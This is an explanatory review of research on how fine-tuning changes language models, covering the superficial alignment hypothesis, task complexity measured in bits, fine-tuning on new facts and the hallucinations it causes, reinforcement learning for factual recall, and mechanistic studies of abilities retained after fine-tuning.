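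Like the chat models, the corrected base models gave no toxic or unsafe answers on tests of toxic and harmful output. The table shows the remaining gap on GSM8K (percentage of correct answers) and TruthfulQA (percentage of true and informative answers).

| Test and model | Base | URIAL prompt | LIMA examples | Output layer only | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
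| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 71 |

The output layer accounts for 53 per cent of the chat model's gain on GSM8K at 7B and 62 per cent at 13B. On one problem about the total price of several boxes of pastries, the base model added the prices of single boxes and ignored the quantities. With the corrected output layer, it set out the calculation properly and worked out three subtotals, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also improved the model's ability to reason and integrate context.

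One addition error is weak evidence for that, and a shallow change isn't necessarily small. The output matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, far more than a prompt of a few hundred words could specify. But every layer of the network processes the prompt, so the right prompt may get the model to do a task that changing the output layer can't.

### Measuring fine-tuning in bits

By this point researchers had called fine-tuning superficial because it needed few examples, few changed weights or only a prompt, and had called it deep because scores kept rising or because one layer was not enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried in 2026 to put all of this on one scale. They define a task T as a set of inputs with a probability for each, together with a rule for scoring outputs. For word problems, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a program's score is its average over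 the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

and its complexity given a model with weights θ is

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can read θ

The second definition doesn't count the model's weights towards the program's length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it. The difference is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Nobody can measure this difference for word problems, because that would require finding the shortest program that interprets English and does arithmetic without a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues presume that this program would be very long and measure only the complexity with the model.

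Each of the lightweight methods can be written as a program. For a prompt, the program contains the compressed text, unpacks it and places it before every question. The compression uses the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Text that the model expects therefore adds very little to the program's length. For fine-tuning on examples, the program contains the compressed examples and trains the model on them before answering any questions.

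The remaining method uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The program stores these extra weights directly. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, while the smallest adapter for it has 8,192, which take up 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. In every case, the program's length includes the Python script but not the standard software libraries it calls.

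Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest. One of the shortest, at 4,358 bits, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. Another, at 3,992 bits, raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

The script takes up most of those bits. A script that runs the base model takes 2,952 bits, one that adds a prompt takes 3,704, and one that trains on examples takes 2,832. The adapter script alone takes 8,376, so neither short program can be an adapter. Even with the shortest script, the 4,358-bit program has at most 1,526 bits, less than 200 bytes, for everything it adds about word problems.

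Further improvement requires a far longer program. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4 per cent with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, so the last six points took roughly 275 times as many bits as the entire first program. Even longer programs brought no substantial gain.

### What the models' own fine-tuning changed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then ran the same methods on models before and after their developers fine-tuned them. The pre-trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4 per cent, only with a program of about 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The fine-tuned model reached 82.8 per cent and gained little from programs longer than about 10^4 bits. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 × 10^6 bits for its best score on GSM8K and 2.5 × 10^7 for its best on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as using no commas.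 The fine-tuned Olmo also gained little beyond 10^4 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that later training makes it easy to reach.

The 6.2 gigabytes are a very loose upper bound. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 4.8 × 10^10 bits, so this program is a complete new set of weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues obtained these weights by training on their full dataset, whose size they put at about 3 × 10^7 bits. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The 6.2 gigabytes reflect how the researchers stored the result and are a poor measure of how much the model had to learn. The true drop is therefore smaller than the one from 5 × 10^10 bits to 10^4, but still large.

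Some of that drop may come from earlier training for the tests. The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in fine-tuning, and a model already trained on such questions needs no further examples of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect. They also ran the comparison on translation and a test of logical inference, but their headline figures come from GSM8K and IFEval.

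The comparison also spans both mid-training and fine-tuning, because the pre-trained versions date from the end of the first training stage. Mid-training was long for SmolLM3 and may have produced much of the rise from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. That rise matters for the filtering hypothesis because no program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried brought the pre-trained model close to the higher score. Either they missed a program that could do so, or the later stages added something substantial.

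### Do the definitions answer the critics?

The results for Olmo 3 32B support the reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the last few points on a task can take far more information than all the rest. The two groups hardly disagree about the data. Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance keeps improving with more examples, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that it keeps improving with longer programs. Anyone who cares about the last ten points can still read these results as evidence for the critics.

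The reply to Chen and colleagues is more convincing. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were long and scored poorly on GSM8K, while other methods scored higher with fewer bits. Failing to learn arithmetic through the output layer is therefore weak evidence that the base model can't do it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single linear layer can extract it.

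This doesn't explain why the URIAL prompt did worse on GSM8K than the output layer in the older results. But that prompt shows how to chat, whereas the short programs for Olmo could include worked problems. Olmo 3 is also two years newer than Llama-2 and may have learned more mathematics in pre-training.

### Does a short program mean the ability was already there?

The length of a program measures how much information it adds, but not how long it runs or how hard it was to find. Leaving out the search is reasonable for this purpose, because anything useful the search discovered has to appear in the finished program. But a developer still has to do the search. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on a set of 395,000 mathematics examples to find their adapters for GSM8K.

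Leaving out the running time matters more. Suppose a ten-kilobyte program makes up arithmetic problems, lets a base model attempt them, checks the answers and reinforces whatever worked, and after months of this the model can do something it could not do before. Because the program is short, the task has low complexity given the base model, and by this definition the change is superficial, even though the model learned the skill during fine-tuning. Low task complexity can therefore be consistent with either view of where the skill came from.

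The shortest programs for Olmo 3, by contrast, do very little computing before they answer. If the program is a prompt, the weights don't change, so the base model itself solves 72 per cent of the problems. If the program is a handful of training examples, they total at most 1,526 bits, which is too little to teach arithmetic to a model that can't do any. In these cases it is fair to conclude that the base model already had the ability. The longest adapters don't support that conclusion, because they could hold skills the base model did not have. The best scores on IFEval took programs of about 1.25 megabytes, enough to store the plain text of two novels.

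## Can fine-tuning add facts?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model new facts, but slowly, and a model that learns many of them tends to start making mistakes about facts it used to get right. More often, fine-tuning affects factual accuracy by making the model more or less likely to produce facts its weights already hold. A model can therefore become more accurate after fine-tuning without learning any new facts.

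### Absent, encoded or produced

A fact can be absent from a language model's weights, encoded in them but not recalled, or recalled reliably. If a model names the wrong city as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, it may never have learned the right one or may have failed to recall it. Researchers can't tell which from a single wrong answer, so they probe each fact in several ways.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected 170 answers to each question from the base model. They placed ten different sets of four solved examples before the question and, for each set, recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. If none was right, they labelled the fact unknown. For PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, 36 per cent of the facts in their collection were unknown. Another 24 per cent were highly known, meaning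 that the most probable answer was right with all ten sets of examples.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, showed models the Wikipedia passage that states a fact, cut off just before the name or date being tested. The model either continued the passage or answered a question placed at the end of it. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

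Both tests can be wrong. An answer that the model gives in 1% of attempts has a one-in-five chance of never appearing in 160 attempts, so the model has encoded some of the facts labelled unknown.

Guessing causes the opposite error, in which a fact the model doesn't know is counted as known. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its most probable answers included film director and actor, and its randomly sampled answers included musician and journalist. Journalist is correct, so the fact counted as weakly known, but a model that merely listed common professions would also give that answer eventually.

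A passage can likewise give away the missing name. Calderon and colleagues left out completions that seemed guessable and did not let the models reason before answering. A model answered all four questions without reasoning but failed both passage tasks in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, so the test rarely misses a fact that the model can readily produce. The test could still miss facts that no passage or question brings out, and it can't show whether a fact entered the weights in pre-training or later.

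### Teaching a model new facts

The experiment with GPT-3.5 and recent news suggested that a behaviour delta can carry new facts, but that delta came from further training on articles. Gekhman and colleagues studied ordinary supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share of facts the model didn't already know. They compared models when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when the models answered every training question correctly.

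So PaLM 2-S did learn the new facts, at least well enough to answer the questions it had trained on. It learned them much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known facts. At the early stopping point, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set left test accuracy at that point almost unchanged, but with longer training, they lowered it a lot.

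The table shows the percentage of test questions that models answered correctly after training on one category of facts at a time. The test questions did not appear in training.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
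| Sometimes the most probable answer | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Only ever right in random draws | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44 per cent of the questions that were easiest for its base model. Training on facts that the base model had only ever got right in randomly sampled answers also lowered the score on those questions, from 95.0 to 73.5 per cent. Training for just as long on the two best-known categories changed little, so the length of training alone did not cause the drops. The results also support the sampling test, because the models correctly answered at most 3.2 per cent of the test questions about unknown facts, whichever category they trained on. This suggests that the models could easily recall few of those facts.

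Gekhman and colleagues summarised the trend with a linear regression over all their mixtures and training lengths:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Test accuracy falls by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the training set that consists of newly learned facts. The formula explains 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. On seven kinds of question that the training sets did not cover, the pattern was the same but the coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a measure of hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers, because the model could answer the test questions only from what it already knew.

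Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how models learn facts from the start of training. They trained small models, typically with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. To distinguish knowledge from memory of exact sentences, they tested each person's attributes in wordings the model had not seen for that person.

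The networks first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. They then hit a plateau, making almost no progress for a period whose length grew nearly in proportion to the number of people, before learning facts about individuals. During the plateau, they were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

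As soon as the networks learned facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. This kind of hallucination arises without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the networks on new people quickly corrupted the facts they had stored about the original people. These networks are tiny compared with a chat model, but the damage resembles what Gekhman and colleagues found in PaLM 2-S.

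### Why new facts damage old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models and looked for the cause. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned how to answer such questions, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. As the model then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy remained stable when the unknown facts were left out of training. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

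There were three possible explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the answers. New facts might displace old ones because the model has limited space. Or new facts might interfere with particular old facts that the network represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about two kinds of names: realistic ones, such as Bergadena, a fictional city said to be in Greece, and arbitrary codes, such as Loc_fcfb42.

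With realistic names, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and it forgot sharply more as the number of new facts grew. With codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Both versions trained the model to answer questions about things it did not know, so a habit of answering anyway should have caused similar damage in both. If the model had run out of space, it should also have forgotten facts in the version with codes. Interference is therefore the more likely explanation, although the habit of answering could still contribute to hallucinations in other settings.

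Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they trained only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The table gives the percentages of correct answers at the end of training.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
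| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, without new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach the model a task, but not one who wants to update its knowledge.

The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts with little loss of accuracy on held-out ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and then trained on the full set with a penalty on the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the current model's. This resembles the penalty for drift in reinforcement learning, with a lightly fine-tuned model as the reference. Accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak,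 and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty (a final difference of less than 1.5 points).

These results show that fine-tuning can add facts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning taught a 1.5B model over 90 per cent of 8,000 facts that it had never produced before, and the damage to its knowledge of other facts was largely avoidable. But the model was tested on the same questions it had trained on. Answering them in reverse, or using the facts in a longer argument, would be a harder test.

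Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. The base model answered 82.0 per cent of factual questions correctly. Accuracy was 79.5 per cent after standard fine-tuning, 85.2 with self-distillation and 86.0 with only the attention layers trained. Attention-only training had taught the model almost no new facts in the main experiment, so the four-point gain here presumably came from better use of facts learned in pre-training.

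### Copying a stronger model's answers

Interest in new facts and hallucination grew partly out of attempts to copy ChatGPT cheaply. A developer who fine-tunes a weaker model on a stronger model's answers might hope to transfer knowledge as well as style, since the answers contain facts the weaker model may lack. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and the first Llama models, fine-tuning them on up to 150 million tokens. The data included about 50,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users and 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection.

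Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of answers from the best model fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The model also matched ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the base model and 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. But accuracy on tests of exam knowledge, factual questions and programming did not improve, and sometimes fell. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had done, but its explanation was completely wrong.

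On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the 13B base model scored 20 per cent, the general copy 15 and ChatGPT 31. A specialised copy, fine-tuned on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of this test, scored 27.

These scores don't show how many facts the copies gained or lost. An answer had to match a reference answer exactly, so a model trained to chat in full sentences could lose points without forgetting anything. The specialised copy may also have gained points by learning to answer briefly. A few of the 6,000 pairs may have contained facts that the test covered, but given the trivia results with proxy-tuning, most of the gain more likely came from learning the answer format.

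Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has, and they recommend improving base models over collecting more imitation data. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for the amounts of data they used. They allow that imitation could transfer broad knowledge, but say it would take an enormous and varied dataset, closer in size to those used in pre-training.

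### Training on facts the model already has

The choice of training facts matters even when none of them is new to the model. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) split question sets into a better-known and a lesser-known half and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on each. Models trained on the better-known half were more accurate, by 7 per cent on MMLU, 6 per cent on PopQA and 4 per cent on EntityQuestions. (The last two consist of short questions about people, places and works.) They also did as well as models trained on the whole set. On MMLU, training on only the best-known 30 per cent of questions gave up to 2.5 per cent higher accuracy than training on the whole set.

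With real models, some of the lesser-known facts may have been absent from pre-training. Ghosal and colleagues therefore also trained a small model on artificial facts, all of which appeared in its pre-training data, some often and some rarely. Before fine-tuning, the model could complete all of them in their original form. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts still beat fine-tuning on the rarest by about 10 per cent. New facts can't explain this advantage, since all the facts were already in the pre-training data. The advantage shrank when the model had more pre-training.

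One explanation is that a model asked for a person's occupation can either use what it has stored about that person or guess a common occupation such as actor. If the fact is only weakly stored, fine-tuning on it mostly reinforces the guessing. The model then pays less attention to the name and more to the type of question, including when it is asked about other people.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with a single attention layer. They define the salience of a fact with subject s, relation r and answer a as

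S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where φ turns a token into a vector and W_V is the matrix in which the network stores its associations. Salience is the score that the subject alone gives the right answer. The network answers wrongly once the share of its attention on the subject is at or below d/S, for some constant d. If d were 1, a fact with a salience of 10 would survive until attention to the subject had dropped to 10 per cent, while a fact with a salience of 2 would already fail at 50 per cent. The weak fact is still in the matrix, so the model has not forgotten it in the sense of losing it from the weights.

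Real models have many layers, and attention probably doesn't explain all of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers on a mixture of known and unknown facts and found little damage. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because half of their training set was highly known facts, which in the theory counteract the shortcut. But they also saw damage when they trained only the feed-forward layers, and that needs a different explanation, such as interference.

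Fine-tuning a model on facts it recalls inconsistently can give higher accuracy than fine-tuning it on the facts it recalls most reliably. In the experiment with PaLM 2-S, training on facts that the model produced with some prompts but not others gave the highest accuracy, 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for highly known facts. A model trained only on its easiest facts gets no practice with those it recalls less reliably.

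### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it any text that states the right answer. Rewarding a lucky guess can still teach the model a fact about a training question, so the informative test is whether it also improves on questions about other facts. Three recent studies found that it does.

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues carefully separated the training and test facts. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur together in very large text collections. For training, they chose questions that Qwen3 had failed to answer and whose subject and answer never occur together. For testing, they chose questions that Qwen3 had failed to answer in three attempts, even though the subject and answer often occur together.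 The two sets covered different relations, so a model trained on questions about birthplaces, for example, would not be tested on birthplaces.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, told three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning, so that a gain could not come from working out the answer in writing. They also removed every test question about the same fact as a training question. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

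| Study and model | Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Frequent facts it had failed to produce | 0 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| Ma and Hewitt, GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Ma and Hewitt, GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
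| Yang and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 34.1 |

For GPT-OSS, supervised fine-tuning means training on the model's own correct reasoning and answers. In the other rows, it means training on the reference answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model has to keep generating new answers during training. When it trained on correct answers generated once at the start, its score on the held-out facts rose only to 2.4 per cent. When it generated new answers for every batch, the score reached 9.6 per cent, almost as high as with full reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less probable. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to learning from wrong answers. Repeated training on correct answers alone raised Llama's score to only 36.7 per cent, about ten points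 below reinforcement learning. The two teams' results may differ because they generated new answers at different frequencies.

Yang and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers reinforcement learning corrects. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question. After training, they retested the questions on which the model's most probable answer had been wrong. Training had corrected about 52 per cent of these answers where 9 to 16 of the samples had been correct, and about 84 per cent where at least 65 had been. Even where none of the samples had been correct, it corrected 6 to 13 per cent.

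A fact can be present in a model even if none of 128 sampled answers is correct. If the correct answer has a probability of 2.3 per cent, about one in twenty sets of 128 samples will not contain it. Yang and colleagues make the same point and interpret the repairs as facts that were present but deeply suppressed. When they allowed up to 256 attempts per question, the models from before training did nearly as well as the trained ones, as the frequency version of the filtering hypothesis predicts.

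The questions with no correct sample were also the most useful to train on. They made up about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83 per cent of the full gain. Over many attempts the right answer occasionally came up, and rewarding it made it more common.

### Recall, format or guessing?

Only some of these gains come from better recall. Under strict matching, GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent. When Ma and Hewitt used another model to pick out the answer from the surrounding text, the gain was only 9.9 points. Nearly two-thirds of the original gain therefore came from a change in how the model wrote its answers.

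Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge the answers instead of using strict matching, but it wrongly rejected some correct ones. They compared its verdicts with people's on 200 answers. Agreement was 89 per cent before reinforcement learning and 95 per cent after it, and every disagreement was a correct answer that the judge had rejected. The judge was therefore wrongly rejecting about 11 per cent of answers before training and 5 per cent afterwards. If the sample was representative, about 6 points of the measured gain came from this drop in wrong rejections. The sample is too small to give an exact figure, but gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions probably overstate the change in recall.

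Better guessing is harder to rule out. If the reward treats a refusal like a wrong answer, refusing has no advantage over guessing, so training may replace refusals with guesses, some of which will be correct. A model can also learn which kinds of answer tend to be correct. Removing duplicate facts doesn't prevent better guessing. Using different relations, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes it less likely, although a general willingness to guess would carry over from one relation to another. They also chose test facts that the model had failed to answer correctly, so it would have got a few right on another attempt without any training. The score of 1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this effect was small.

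The reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B wrote after training gives little evidence of whether the model was recalling answers or guessing them. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in quality. The trained model often just stated the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that any text that helps the model recall a fact is good reasoning for this purpose, whether or not it makes sense to a reader. But a model that had only become better at guessing could write similar reasoning.

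Experiments that leave the weights unchanged give more direct evidence of recall. Zhang and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about the meaning of medical codes, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3 answered 54.1 per cent correctly, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from the same base, answered 77.8 per cent correctly. When the prompt told the models to work through the classification from chapter to section to code, DeepSeek-V3's score rose to 71.7 per cent and the gap between the two models shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. The prompt did not contain the codes' meanings, so DeepSeek-V3 must have already encoded many of the facts it failed to use when answering directly.

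Reinforcement learning did little to improve scores on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The models in the study by Yang and colleagues started at about 4 to 5 per cent and hardly changed, and GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning can't make facts easier to retrieve if the model almost never produces them, or add facts the model lacks.

### Storage or recall in recent models

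Calderon and colleagues used their passage test to find out whether models more often lack a fact or fail to recall it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to produce about a quarter to a third of them when answering without reasoning. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11 or 12 per cent. Storage is still a serious limit for small models. Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85 per cent of the facts at 1 billion weights and 23 per cent at 27 billion.

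The definitions exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that had a 0.9 probability of passing each task or question, independently of the others, would appear to encode 99 per cent of the facts but know only 66 per cent, even though the questions were no harder than the passages. This may also widen the gap in recall between popular and obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and recalled 84.6 per cent of those it had encoded. For the least visited pages, the figures were 94.5 and 63.3 per cent.

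Other results don't depend on this asymmetry. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the questions followed the direction of the original text and 74 per cent when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the models, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. When models designed to reason failed to produce a fact directly, reasoning recovered it in 40 to 65 per cent of cases if the fact was encoded, but in at most 20 per cent if it wasn't. Such a large difference would be less likely if reasoning only improved guesses.

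Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's recall of facts like these without adding new ones. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.1 per cent on Natural Questions, about the same as the 72B model's 34.6 per cent before such training. The 72B model reached 49.6 per cent after the same kind of training, so fine-tuning did not remove the larger model's advantage.

That advantage may not come only from extra facts. In the artificial experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, more pre-training made facts easier to extract even when the model had already stored them all. Larger pre-training did most to reduce factual errors in the 2023 experiments with emulated fine-tuning, perhaps partly by storing the same facts more firmly. Those experiments counted errors in finished answers, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of storing more facts. The conclusion about recall applies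 mainly to subjects that Wikipedia covers. Facts from specialised records, or about events after a model's training data ends, may well be absent from the model, in which case better recall won't help.

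## What does fine-tuning change inside the network?

If fine-tuning only filters, an ability that disappears from a model's answers should still be in its weights, and new behaviour should come from parts the base model already had. Researchers have tested both predictions by looking inside networks. Old abilities usually remain in the weights after light fine-tuning. New behaviour reuses many old parts, but chat models refuse harmful requests through a different mechanism from their base models, and some features of chat models seem to have no counterpart in the base model.

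### Models with known abilities

Nobody knows exactly which abilities a real language model gained in pre-training, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed one. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. They wrote abilities directly into the weights of some models with Tracr, a tool that turns a program into a network, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

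In their main experiment, a model learned in pre-training to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only the letter b, and examined what happened to its ability to count a. They varied the share of pre-training examples in which b was the letter to count (0.1, 10 or 30 per cent). They also varied how many of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a. On those strings, the model could use a shortcut and get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

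Jain and colleagues call an old ability strongly relevant to a new task if a simple adaptation of it gives right answers in general, and weakly relevant if the adaptation works only on examples like those in the fine-tuning set. Counting a is weakly relevant to counting b, because counting a and adding one works only on strings with exactly one more b than a. Models with little practice at counting b relied on this shortcut and did badly on other strings. Models with more practice learned to count b properly, provided that the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings.

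The models that relied on the shortcut got much worse at counting a. But when the researchers had fine-tuned them gently, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the models worse at counting b. The deleted neurons had apparently done little more than turn one count into the other. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. They also used a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained to predict the number of a's from the network's activations (the numbers it computes for each token). The probe was mostly accurate, and its accuracy dropped only when the model had had little training on b and the researchers had fine-tuned it at the higher of their two learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights.

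The last test was to train the models to count a again and see how long it took.

| Model | Steps until it counted a reliably |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on b, after 10 or 30 per cent practice with b | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on b, after 0.1 per cent practice with b | about 3,000 |
| Pre-trained to count b instead of a | 4,500, at the higher learning rate only |

When the pre-trained model already had the ability that the new task required, fine-tuning left its other abilities almost intact. When it had to adapt a weakly relevant ability, relearning the old ability took about two-thirds as long as learning it from scratch, which is much weaker evidence that it had survived. The two fine-tuning learning rates were only a tenth and a hundredth of the pre-training average, so heavier fine-tuning might destroy more of what the model had learned.

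Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Both fine-tuned story models in the table were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
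|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| The same, plus randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| No twists in pre-training | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only 16 stories. The pattern is still fairly convincing, because after both 30 and 300 steps, all six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the model pre-trained without twists.

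Jain and colleagues used that model only as a baseline, but after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning it wrote twists about as often as the other models. Fine-tuning had taught it to write twists, which its pre-training data did not contain, although it may have put them together from other storytelling skills.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Real chat models also seem to keep facts where their base models had them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with Meta's chat version. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and a true one, "The city of Paris is in France". They then copied the activations for one token at one layer from the true statement into the false one and measured how far the model's output moved towards "true". They repeated this for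 every token and layer to map where each model uses the fact.

The base and fine-tuned models' maps correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements, including one drawn from the fine-tuning data. These figures may overstate the similarity, because the researchers set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. The maps also show only where a model uses a fact, not how it represents it. When Du, Li and colleagues copied activations from the base model into a fine-tuned one, the verdict almost always changed as expected. Copying from a fine-tuned model into the base model often failed. Evidently, fine-tuned models can still use the base model's representations but have also developed some that don't work in the base model.

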